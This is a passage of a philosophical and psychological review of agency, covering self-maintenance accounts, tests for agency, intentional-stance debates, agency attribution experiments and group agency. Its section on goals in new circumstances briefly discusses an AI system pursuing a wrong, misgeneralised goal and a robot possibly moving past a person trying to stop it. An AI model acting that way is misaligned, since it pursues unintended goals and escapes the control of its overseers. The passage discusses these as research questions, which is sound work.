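The cell can fail to keep itself going, and this gives it a norm. Some conditions allow it to continue and others destroy it, so it must do certain things to go on existing, whether or not anyone is watching. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow the laws of physics. An agent on this account is a self-sustaining system that adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. Barandiaran and colleagues apply their three conditions to several cases.

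| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Serves the system's own norm? | Agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

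These verdicts are about particular interactions, so the person with the tremor is still an agent when she picks up a cup. An active source also doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, uses the wind and steers with small movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver's own muscles began the descent.

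The thermostat doesn't qualify because it doesn't build or repair itself. Keeping the room at 20 degrees is good for the residents, but the thermostat doesn't need the warmth to continue existing.

This account may recognise too many individuals. Clover depends on bees for pollination, and bees feed on clover. If we treat them as processes in a network, each helps to sustain the other, so together they seem to meet the definition of an individual. Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-sustaining systems to overlap and to contain one another, so they needn't choose between the bee and the larger network. But anyone who asks whether there is an agent in the field must still specify which system they mean.

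The account also has trouble with goals that don't help an agent survive, as when a person gives her life for a stranger. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain such goals because they also allow norms to come from self-sustaining habits and social practices. On their view, agency doesn't require life, although life is sufficient for it when the organism has to regulate its surroundings. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still treats agency as organised autonomy, from the simplest cells to people. But the more kinds of self-sustaining pattern the account accepts as sources of norms, the less clearly it excludes a machine whose routines keep one another going.

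If agency requires self-maintenance, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would not be an agent, however cleverly it planned. We also couldn't call a chess program an agent just because its goal of winning explains its moves. Abel and colleagues could reply that treating self-maintenance as the only source of meaningful goals is itself a choice of frame. A cell repairs its membrane in any frame, but this doesn't settle whether agency should be defined by self-repair.

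### Rules that change

Kagan and colleagues look for a necessary condition for agency in how a system processes information. They don't claim that their condition is sufficient. They divide systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems also respond to past inputs, but the rule they follow stays the same.
- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

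They think that only Class III systems can be agents. In symbols, with I for the input, R for the response, T for the rule, G for the way the rule changes and ε for random error, a simple Class III system follows

R(t) = T(t)[I(t)] + ε(t)

T(t + 1) = G(T(t), R(t))

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each class and gave all three the same alternating signal. The Class I device switched instantly. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. It lagged behind the signal but, once settled, repeated the same pattern every cycle. The Class III device was a memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, and its pattern drifted from one cycle to the next.

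This is a real difference between the devices, but the classes are harder to apply than the simulation suggests. The simulated Class I device is supposed to be a thermostat, but it turns on and off on a fixed schedule regardless of its input, so it is more like a timer. Kagan and colleagues also put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although both names usually refer to thermostats that switch the heating fully on or off.

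A more basic problem is that we can describe the same system as having either a changing rule or a fixed one. Suppose a thermostat stores the temperature at which it switches on, and lowers it by one degree whenever the heating has run for six hours. If the stored number is part of the rule, the thermostat changes its own rule and belongs in Class III. But we could also treat the number as part of its memory. The thermostat would then belong in Class II, because it would always follow the same rule, which is to heat the room when it is colder than the stored number and lower that number by one degree after six hours of heating.

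We can do the same with the equations by treating T as a state that the system remembers and G as part of a fixed rule for updating it. Kagan and colleagues could reply that a rule changes more slowly than ordinary memory, as it does in their simulation. An observer can measure how slowly something changes, but someone still has to decide how slowly it must change to count as a rule. So their account also depends on a frame, much as Abel and colleagues say adaptation does.

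### What if the mouse's actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and they propose testing for agency by changing those effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

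In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

The experimenters can then change the ice or the location of the cheese. The table shows what the mouse should do in each case.

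| Chance of ending up where it meant to go | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that always turns right would look the same as a cheese-seeking mouse in the first row but not in the second or third. The third row is especially informative because a mouse that wants the cheese on the right has to set off left and rely on slipping.

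The test can also separate final goals from instrumental ones, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't always do. Suppose the experimenters hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If it keeps adapting, it also wanted to be in a particular place.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on when the room falls below 20 degrees and leave it on as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The same applies to most programs that learn from reward. The finished program doesn't adapt when its actions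 start to have different effects, but training would have produced a different program if the actions had had those effects then.

A bacterium might also fail this test. If its usual movements began to carry it away from food, it might be unable to correct them in its lifetime, although its descendants might evolve to do so. Barandiaran and colleagues treat the bacterium as a clear example of an agent, but it would then pass only if we included its evolution.

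The test also works only if the system can find out about the change. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved may go the wrong way even if it wants the cheese. The experimenters can let it learn over repeated trials, but they have to decide how many to allow, and more systems will pass if they have longer to adapt.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include in the model. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. If the model includes the predictions, the test finds two agents: an actor whose goal is a high rating from the critic, and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model that leaves out the predictions has one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

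They reject another model, which keeps the critic's predictions but treats the actor as a mere mechanism. Someone who used it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. The two accurate models differ about how many agents the system contains, but both imply that the system as a whole is trying to get reward. The choice of variables therefore affects the verdict, but some choices lead to false conclusions about what the system would do.

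### A rock and a table of conversations

Considering what would have happened under different conditions also helps rule out empty interpretations. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object goes through the states of every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. If he was right, a rock could run the same program as a thermostat or a chess computer.

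He chooses the labels afterwards. Suppose a thermostat is on for two minutes, off for one and then on for another. A nearby rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its particles keep moving and its surroundings keep affecting it. We can label its states during the first, second and fourth minutes "on" and its state during the third minute "off". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the thermostat.

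The philosopher David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that the object must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't occur. If the room had been colder in the third minute, the thermostat would have stayed on. The rock would have been in a slightly different physical state that we hadn't labeled, and nothing about the rock determines which label to add.

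Chalmers found that some objects could still meet this requirement too easily. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings could run any automaton that has no inputs. He therefore also required each part of a program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object. Those parts of the object must affect one another as the program describes. A rock with a clock and a dial doesn't have this structure.

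This reasoning also excludes describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, since that description fails as soon as someone moves it. But it doesn't exclude every trivial goal. McGregor and colleagues' results cover complete policies, so describing a system as having the goal of doing whatever it does is correct even in circumstances that never occur. To rule out that goal, we could prefer shorter descriptions or use the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. A robot that only twitches would fail their test because it would twitch the same way whatever effects its twitches had.

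The philosopher Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) raises the opposite problem by describing a machine that does everything right without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would reply sensibly to any remark, even one that nobody ever makes, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

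Someone who judged the machine by its conversation would have every reason to take the intentional stance. If they told it that its holiday plan had fallen through, it would suggest a better one, because the programmers had stored that conversation too. The machine would be a true believer by the standard in *True Believers*, which requires nothing further of a system's insides.

Dennett replied to this kind of example that nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations grows too quickly. Suppose a person makes ten remarks and has 1,000 sensible options each time. The machine would need a reply for each of about 10³⁰ possible histories, over a hundred times the number of atoms in a human body. With thirty remarks it would need about 10⁹⁰ replies, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that can hold such conversations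 must therefore produce its replies using less storage, for example by keeping track of what the other person has said and what follows from it.

Block could accept these numbers, because his argument is about what intelligence is, not what engineers can build. If his machine is possible in principle, intelligence can't consist only of giving the right replies. The same reasoning applies to agency if being an agent requires a system to represent its goals or work out how to achieve them. But Dennett is right that behaviour is good evidence about real systems. If a machine deals sensibly with a very wide range of situations, we can be fairly sure it isn't just looking up the answers.

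### Why expect the same goal in new circumstances?

Evidence of this kind may not cover situations that nobody has observed, which is why Rohin Shah asked jbkjr about them. Shah generally accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency. He is concerned about the argument that an AI system could cause a catastrophe because it has the wrong goal. Anyone who makes this argument is predicting that the system will do something it has never done before. If having a goal means only that a certain method predicts the system's behavior well, the goal doesn't explain why the method should keep working.

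Suppose a warehouse robot has always taken parcels to bay 3, which has a green lamp above it. We could say that it wants to reach the lamp or that it wants to reach bay 3. Say we initially think the lamp is three times as likely to be the goal. Both goals predict every delivery perfectly, so after 10,000 deliveries the ratio is still three to one. If someone then moves the lamp to bay 5, we can't tell from the robot's past deliveries where it will go.

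jbkjr and Shah came to agree that the intentional stance explains what we mean when we call the robot an agent, but that we need something else to justify predictions about bay 5. An intentional description is more likely to be right about new situations if it closely matches what causes the behaviour.

Shah lists three things that could help. One is extrapolating from trends. If 45 out of 50 similar robots followed the lamp when someone moved it, this one probably will too. Such evidence is easy to use, but it gets weaker as the new situation becomes less like the old ones. It is weakest for events that have never happened, which are the ones Shah is concerned about.

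Another approach is to study the training method's inductive biases, meaning which rules it tends to produce out of the many that fit the training data. If robots trained this way usually learn locations more readily than colours, we should have started with different odds. This can help even when no robot has faced the new situation, but it doesn't show what this particular robot has learned.

The third is to look at the mechanism. We could cover the robot's camera, or find the part of its program that responds to green and switch it off. If the robot still went to bay 3, it probably wasn't following the lamp. These tests give more direct evidence, and they resemble the experiments that Kenton and colleagues recommend. But in a large neural network, the relevant part may be hard to find, and researchers can't safely create some of the situations they most want to know about.

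A realist interpretation of the intentional stance can explain why these further investigations are relevant. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the stance's success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. A driving licence is likewise evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. List compares this inference from the stance's success to our reason for believing in gravity, which is that it explains so much.

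List also gives two conditions for a mental state to be the cause that makes the difference to an action. Without the state, the agent wouldn't perform the action, and with it, the agent would also perform the action in other similar circumstances. If the robot has an internal state that represents the lamp and meets both conditions, we have a reason to expect it to go to bay 5, which the stance by itself didn't give us.

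This claim covers only similar situations. A robot that follows the lamp to another bay might not follow it into a road or past a person trying to stop the robot. To predict what it would do in those cases, we would need to know what else affects its choice and whether the state that represents the lamp would still control its movements. Calling the robot an agent doesn't answer either question, but it suggests what to look for inside the robot.

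## What makes people see an agent in one thing and a mechanism in another?

People usually decide whether to treat something as an agent without looking inside it or calculating anything. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people make this decision. In some experiments, the psychologists change the thing and see whether observers describe it differently. In others, they keep the thing the same and change the observer's situation.

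### A film of two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a silent film of about two and a half minutes twice. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The experimenters made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance at a time and photographing each position.

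In the first experiment, 34 women wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the men fight. Only one woman used almost entirely geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" and wrote that it broke through the sides after "finding no opening".

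In the second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of people, so the results don't show what the women would have seen unprompted. They do show how much people agree once they take this view. Of the 36 women, 35 thought the large triangle was aggressive or something similar, and 27 thought the disc was timid or dependent. The women agreed more about who was fighting whom than about why. Half of them said that two men were fighting over a woman, but one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

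Heider and Simmel tentatively traced these judgements to particular movements. The small triangle and the disc seem to belong together because they arrive and leave together. The large triangle seems to win the fight because it hits more often and the small one ends up motionless against a wall.

A third group, of 44 women, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, although their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioner, and in another, two parents argue over a child. But these women had to answer questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was, so it isn't surprising that they described people.

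When Heider and Simmel listed the scenes of their film, they themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated and hard to understand. This fits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance can pick out a pattern that a list of movements would obscure. But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, so their film doesn't show how people react to moving shapes in general.

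Later researchers compared different kinds of movement. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a standard set of 12 animations of two triangles. In some, the triangles bounce around without interacting. In others, they move in a certain direction and coordinate with each other. In a third group, one triangle seems to influence the other's mind. *When shapes are more than shapes* reproduces a scene of this kind, in which a mother persuades her child to go out. How often people use words for intentions when describing the triangles depends on the type of movement.

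The story needn't be long or involve a conflict. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, newer films convey a range of social plots in 13 to 23 seconds. How people watch may also matter. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* suggests that people who watched a simple animation in a virtual reality headset formed stronger emotional connections with the shapes than people who watched it on a screen.

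### What infants expect of a jumping circle

Adults have seen cartoons and heard many stories, which might explain why they see characters in a film of shapes. Infants have much less of this experience, but they can't describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains the usual procedure. Infants watch one event repeatedly until they get used to it, which researchers call habituation. They then see two variations. If they look longer at one, they can tell the two apart, and researchers usually infer that this variation violated an expectation.

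*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported an experiment that Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. A small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. In one test the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

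Infants looked longer at the jump. They had already seen it many times, so if they had been responding only to unfamiliar movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route.

The infants might also have looked longer because a jump is more interesting to watch than a straight line. To test this, a control group can watch the same jumps with the rectangle off to one side, where it blocks nothing, so the jump is never an efficient way to reach the large circle. If these infants then look equally long in both tests, the other infants' longer looking can't be explained just by jumps being more interesting.

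Csibra and Gergely think infants explain an action by a goal only if the action looks like the most sensible way to reach that goal in the circumstances. This condition resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. The infants seem to expect the circle to pass such a test.

Csibra (2003) notes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that several theorists have proposed that infants rely on cues in how a thing moves, such as whether it starts moving by itself. But Csibra and Gergely report similar results with nine- and twelve-month-olds even after removing all cues that a circle was alive or an agent. An efficient path to a goal may therefore be enough for infants to see a thing as an agent.

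People can see a goal in something without attributing a mind to it. Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives the chicken a goal, and refers only to where it ends up. "It wanted to be on the other side" gives it a desire, which is a state the chicken was in before it crossed. An infant who knows where the rectangle is and where the circle is heading can work out the circle's best route without supposing that the circle knows or wants anything.

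This simpler method fails when someone acts on a false belief. Suppose a girl looks for chocolate in a cupboard after her brother has secretly moved it to the fridge. Going to the cupboard isn't a sensible way to get the chocolate, so an observer has to consider where she thinks it is. Csibra and Gergely propose that children later add beliefs and desires to their explanations partly to make sense of such cases. They admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants already attribute desires.

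A more recent experiment suggests that infants may consider beliefs too. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched rabbits look for a toy. When the rabbits had true beliefs about where it was, infants spent 58.2 per cent of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the box with the toy. When the rabbits falsely believed that the toy was still in its original box, infants spent 57.0 per cent on the rabbit that opened the original box. Infants who considered only where the toy really was should have looked longer at the rabbit that opened the box with the toy in both cases. But these preferences are small, and each comes from about two dozen infants.

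### Knowledge, prediction and company

Adults don't treat everything that moves efficiently as an agent, and they sometimes attribute minds to things that hardly move at all. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain when people anthropomorphise, meaning that they attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or emotions to something that isn't human. Their theory has three factors:

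- **Available knowledge about people.** We know a great deal about ourselves and other people, and we apply it to unfamiliar things, especially if they look or move like us.
- **The need to predict.** We want to understand and control our surroundings, and thinking of something as a person gives us a way to explain what it does.
- **The need for company.** People who lack contact with others may look for it in pets, gadgets or gods.

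*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reviews earlier evidence for the first and third factors. Young children readily attribute human traits to animals, but do so less as they learn more about animals. Lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise their pets and gadgets. People made to feel lonely in experiments described their pets as more human and expressed more belief in supernatural agents such as God.

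Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable and whether they think it deserves moral care.

### Why an unreliable alarm clock seems to have a mind

Before 2010 there was little direct evidence that the need to predict a thing's behavior leads people to see a mind in it. In one study, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, but the dogs may have differed in other ways. Waytz and colleagues therefore ran six studies. In the first, 49 students rated how often their computer caused problems and how far it seemed to have a mind of its own, and the correlation was 0.52. Among another 63 students, the correlation between how often the computer caused problems and how far it seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. These correlations don't show that the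 problems led students to see minds in their computers, because people who know less about computers might both have more trouble with them and be more inclined to see minds in them.

The next four studies were experiments. In this table, every scale starts at 1, which means "not at all".

| What the experimenters varied | People | Average rating for having a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets as unpredictable or predictable | 32 | 2.02 against 1.69, out of 7 |
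| The same, with people in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 against 1.58, out of 5 |
| Whether a robot's answers were half yes and half no, mostly yes, or mostly no | 55 | 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26, out of 5 |
| Whether people were paid to predict a robot's next action | 63 | 2.20 against 1.65, out of 7 |

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would unpredictably do one or the other. Each gadget was described as predictable to half of the participants and unpredictable to the rest, so features such as Clocky's fur can't explain the difference in ratings. But people could control only the predictable gadgets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unpredictability from that of lack of control.

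Waytz and colleagues asked another 39 people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. This makes it a less likely explanation that people simply associate unpredictable behaviour with human beings.

In the brain-scanning study, a region at the front of the brain that people use to think about other minds was more active when they rated unpredictable gadgets. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people may not have been speaking only metaphorically. But the region also responds to rewards and prediction errors, so its activity doesn't show that anyone believed an alarm clock had a mind. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that the region's activity rose and fell with that of other regions involved in thinking about minds.

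In the third experiment, visitors to a museum in Chicago used a computer to ask the Asimo robot ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were random. People attributed more mind to Asimo when it said yes and no equally often than when it mostly said no. When it mostly said yes, the difference from equal answers was too small to be reliable.

The experiment with payments is the clearest evidence that the observer's needs matter. Everyone watched the same videos of a robot doing tasks such as putting away dishes. Each video stopped before the robot had finished. Some people then earned a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next, while the others made no predictions. Those who made predictions rated the robot higher on having intentions, desires and a mind of its own.

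All of these ratings are low. Making a gadget unpredictable moved people's ratings from close to "not at all" to slightly higher. The questions also covered consciousness, free will and emotions, which an observer doesn't need to ascribe to a chess program to predict its moves from its goal of winning. A person could take the intentional stance towards Clocky and still rate it 1 out of 7 for emotions.

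The results also show that what leads people to see an agent differs from what would justify seeing one. If Clocky is equally likely to run away or to jump, nobody can predict it correctly more than half the time, and ascribing a desire to escape doesn't help. For a similar reason, Orseau and colleagues' calculation classified a randomly moving triangle as a device. But people's ratings attributed more mind when behaviour was random.

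In the last study, Waytz and colleagues asked 42 people to describe a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They told participants to treat two of these as humanlike and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanlike ones better. But nobody tested their predictions, and Dennett's defence of the intentional stance requires predictions that succeed, not just a feeling of being able to predict.

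### Choosing between two explanations of a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tried to measure the intentional stance more directly. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short scenes of the humanoid robot iCub, each made up of three photographs. Below each scene were two explanations, one mechanical, such as a calibration problem, and one mental, such as curiosity. People moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

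The average was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is significantly above 0, but that is a weak test, because any answer short of the mechanical end raises the average above 0. The differences between scenes are more informative. Scene averages ranged from about 10 to about 78, although the robot and its facial expression stayed the same.

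People also differed from one another. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. They tended to choose one explanation for a scene instead of leaving the slider near the middle.

People may more readily see intentions in a robot when it is dealing with somebody. In the averages published by Marchesi and colleagues, the 13 scenes with at least one person score about 50, while the other 21 score about 35. Of the nine scenes that score above 50, eight show the robot with one person. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that it made no difference whether the robot was alone or with people, but they based this on an analysis of which scenes people answered in similar ways, which doesn't compare the average scores. The scenes also differ in their actions and in the explanations offered, so we can't tell whether the presence of a person caused the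 higher scores, though that would be plausible.

The wording of the explanations is another problem. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated each sentence from 0 for totally mechanical to 10 for totally mental. The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. Marchesi and colleagues then rewrote 15 of the pairs. They couldn't run a useful comparison with a person in the photographs, because it is strange to explain a person's movements by the calibration of motors.

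A single slider also makes people rate one explanation lower whenever they rate the other higher. Someone might think both that iCub looked at the ball because it was curious and that its motors turned its head, but they couldn't record both views on the slider. On Dennett's account, both could be correct.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed the measure further in two studies and found that it had a reliable structure, meaning that people's answers to its items fit together consistently. This consistency doesn't by itself show that the answers reflect how people would treat a robot in front of them. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* makes a similar point about surveys based on pictures and written stories, which record a considered judgement rather than a direct reaction.

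Other surveys have found less difference between robots and people than the iCub results might suggest. In one described by Marchesi and colleagues, participants read about either a person or a humanoid robot who, for example, baked a fantastic cake or burned it. Participants explained the behaviour of both by mental causes and gave them very similar scores, but were less confident about the robot. They may have found the mental explanation natural without being sure it was true.

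### Does knowing the mechanism change the view?

If people anthropomorphise because they lack a better way to understand something, learning how it works should make them do it less. Children anthropomorphise animals less as they learn about them, which supports this. jbkjr expects perfect understanding of any system to have this effect.

The iCub study is only a weak test. The 17 participants with some familiarity with robots averaged 36.69, while the 89 with none averaged 41.50. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance. People can also be familiar with robots without knowing how they work, for example from meeting them at airports.

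People seem to see agents even in things whose makeup they know. One of Heider and Simmel's participants called the large triangle a villain, though she clearly hadn't forgotten that the characters were shapes, since she joked about their "two-dimensional world". Whether the knowledge helps with prediction may matter more. It didn't help the designers of the early chess programs that Dennett discussed predict what their programs would do.

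None of these experiments used a chatbot. The three-factor theory suggests that many people would readily see one as an agent, because it uses human language, can answer the same question in different ways, and is available to anyone who wants company. The theory's prediction about engineers is less clear. They can also think of the system as a mechanism, but if that doesn't help them predict its next answer, they may talk about what it wants as much as anyone else. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who differ in technical knowledge but have used the same chatbot for the same tasks.

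### Can the observer be wrong?

In these experiments, people's willingness to see an agent changed when the experimenters offered them a dollar. This could be taken as support for the perspective claim, but a realist about agency can say that the payment affected people's judgement of the robot without affecting whether it was an agent. A judgement can depend on the observer even when the fact it concerns does not. For example, a tired hiker may think a hill is steeper than a rested hiker does, although its slope is the same for both.

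A defender of the perspective claim can reply that the two groups viewed the robot differently and that neither was mistaken. For Dennett, which view worked better would still be an objective question. One could investigate this by checking whether people who credited the robot with more intentions also earned more money from their predictions. If they didn't, their view may have satisfied a need to understand the robot without helping them understand it.

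People's judgements of agency also depend on how a thing behaves. They describe triangles that bounce around at random differently from triangles that coordinate, and infants notice when a circle takes an unnecessary detour. This sensitivity makes our impressions of agency useful evidence, but we can still be wrong about what produces the behaviour. Heider and Simmel's viewers were right that the movements formed a pattern easiest to describe in terms of aims, but the aims belonged to the people who had moved the cardboard shapes.

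## Is a company an agent or a set of people and rules?

Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film saw aims in it that belonged to people outside the film. A company also seems to have aims, but the people who might hold them work inside the company.

Suppose a washing machine company announces that it will close a factory. A newspaper reports that the company wants higher profits and believes it can make the machines more cheaply elsewhere. The company's accountant explains the closure differently. The factory's lease ends in June, a bank loan requires lower costs, and the managers' bonuses depend on this year's profit. A company rule also sends any factory that has lost money for three years to the board, which voted to close this one.

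The newspaper's readers can predict much of what the company will do from its goal. They can expect it to keep the factory if the government offers a large enough subsidy, and to look for other savings if a court blocks the closure. They would expect the same with different directors on the board. But they can't work out from the goal who opposed the closure or why it will happen in June. Their predictions will be wrong if the managers keep a loss-making factory open because running a larger company pays them more.

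The accountant can predict the month of the closure, and knows which changes to the loan or the bonuses might have saved the factory. But someone who knows only these details may not notice that many other combinations of leases, loans and votes would also have closed it. Dennett's Martians made a similar mistake when they traced the movements of the stockbroker's fingers but didn't see that he was placing an order. The company can make the same washing machines however we describe it, so this dispute is about its agency, not its ability to solve problems.

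### Three directors and a factory

When people say that a company wants something, they might just mean that most of the people in it do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that ascribing a mental state to a group is always an indirect way of ascribing it to the members, a view that List (2019) quotes and rejects in *Group Responsibility*. On Quinton's view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

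List accepts that Quinton may be right about a social class, which has no procedure for making decisions. But in *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can form and act on attitudes that are not simply the sum of its members' attitudes. They support this with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the company has three directors. They all agree that they should close the factory if and only if it will keep losing money and another factory can take over its work.

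| | Will it keep losing money? | Can another factory take over? | Should we close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority opinions contradict each other even though each director's own opinions are consistent. Each premise has majority support and every director accepts the rule, yet most directors reject the conclusion that follows. A board that adopted every majority opinion would be committed both to closing the factory and to keeping it open.

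To be consistent, the board has to go against the majority on something. If it votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion, it will close the factory, although two of the three directors think it should stay open. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will keep the factory open, but to justify this it must deny a premise that most directors accept. It could also give up the rule, which all three directors accept.

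This conflict need not be rare. If each director were equally likely to accept or reject each premise, independently of the others, it would arise about 9 per cent of the time (in 6 of the 64 possible combinations). Real directors discuss the evidence, so the true figure could be quite different.

List also describes a court that reaches a verdict none of its judges believes. The law makes a defendant liable if he did a certain thing, his contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three think the defendant is not liable. But two judges accept each condition, so the court will find him liable if it votes on the conditions separately. List adds that any democratic group that wants consistent judgements on several logically connected questions must sometimes depart from its majority on one of them.

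Quinton's translation therefore fails for some organised groups. A board can hold that a factory should close even when most of its directors think otherwise. But anyone who knew the directors' answers and the procedure for combining them could work out the board's decision. So the dilemma shows that a company is more than a set of people, but it could still be just a set of people and rules.

Opponents of group agency also point out that members can vote strategically. Suppose the board votes on each premise, and the second director wants to save the factory. She can vote that it will stop losing money, although she believes it will keep losing money. Only the first director then votes that the losses will continue, so the factory stays open. Someone who treated the board as a single mind would conclude that it had become more optimistic about the factory, when one director had misreported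 her opinion.

This objection is strongest for small boards whose members know one another's views and care about the result. It is weaker when a decision depends on thousands of employees who fill in forms without knowing what their answers will lead to.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the dilemma on court decisions. A court sometimes states premises that only a minority of its judges support, along with reasons that a majority supports. Both should carry equal weight as precedents if the court has a mind of its own, but if the majority's reasons carry more weight, the views of most judges could explain the court's influence. The study finds no gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members. This counts against using the dilemma as proof of group minds, but it is only indirect evidence about companies, because staff usually carry out a board's decision without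 asking how each director reasoned.

### The company as a meeting point of contracts

*Theory of the Firm*, by the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), argues that it is a mistake to treat a company as an agent. It describes a company as a legal fiction, an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual, and as a nexus, or meeting point, of contracts among workers, managers, lenders, suppliers and customers.

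On this view, a company behaves much as a market does. When a drought raises the price of wheat, nobody says the wheat market wanted a higher price, because the price results from many people pursuing different aims. Jensen and Meckling think a company's actions arise in the same way, but that people often talk about organisations "as if they were persons with motivations and intentions". They therefore consider it seriously misleading to ask what a company's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility.

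Jensen and Meckling use the word "agent" in another sense, for a person who makes decisions on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A manager is the shareholders' agent, but she has aims of her own. Suppose the shareholders would gain from closing a factory at once, while the manager would lose part of her budget. They spend £1 million on monitoring her, and she spends £0.5 million on guarantees that she won't act against their interests. She still delays the closure by a few months, which costs them another £2 million. Jensen and Meckling call the total, £3.5 million, the agency costs. Someone who assumes that the company simply wants profit can't explain these costs.

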